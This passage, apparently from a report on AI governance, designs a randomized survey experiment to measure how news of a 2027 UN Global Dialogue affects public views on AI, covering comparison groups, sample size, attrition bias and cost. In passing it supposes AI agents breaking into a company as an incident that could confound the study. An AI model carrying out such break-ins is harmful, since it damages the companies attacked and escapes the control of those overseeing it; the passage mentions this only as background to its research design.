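The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, would be a good occasion for a proper test. Researchers could survey participants on all four effects in April, then randomly divide them into two groups. During the meeting, one group would get real news reports about it, and the other would get reports of similar length about another UN meeting, perhaps on oceans. Both groups would answer the same questions again in mid-May.

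The comparison group is there to catch everything else that happens in those weeks. Suppose half of each group is worried about AI in April. In May it is 58% of those who saw the reports and 55% of the others. A survey without a comparison group would credit the Dialogue with eight points. The better estimate subtracts the change that happened anyway:

effect = (58 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 3 percentage points

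The other five points might come from a new model or another break-in.

Detecting an effect as small as three points takes a larger sample than the Harvard talk, which had 89 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group if they compared only the May answers, or fewer if they also used each person's answers from April.

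The researchers should also keep every participant in the analysis. Bakaki and Bernauer removed participants who failed questions about the texts they had received, but the control group received no texts and so lost nobody this way. That may have left a larger share of attentive people in the groups that read about the summit, and attentive people might have become more aware of climate change anyway.

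This design measures how news reports affect the people who read them, which is narrower than the summit's effect on the public, because most people may never see such a report. To get closer to that effect, researchers could instead invite a random half of the participants to follow the meeting and not invite the rest. Suppose the invitation raises the share who follow the meeting by 20 percentage points, and the share who know that the UN cannot ban an AI model by two points. Then, among the people who followed the meeting because of the invitation, the share who know this rose by about ten points, since two is a tenth of 20. This calculation works only if the invitation itself does not reveal the answer.

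Neither version fully solves the problem that arises when the UN meeting is about the incident itself. If agents break into another company in April and delegates spend two days discussing it, reports on the meeting will also cover the break-in. Researchers would then need a third group that reads about the break-in but not the UN's reaction.

A final survey in August would show whether any effect had lasted. At five Swiss francs per response, three surveys of 9,000 people each would cost CHF 135,000, about a twentieth of the extra money the ITU received for its 2025 summit.
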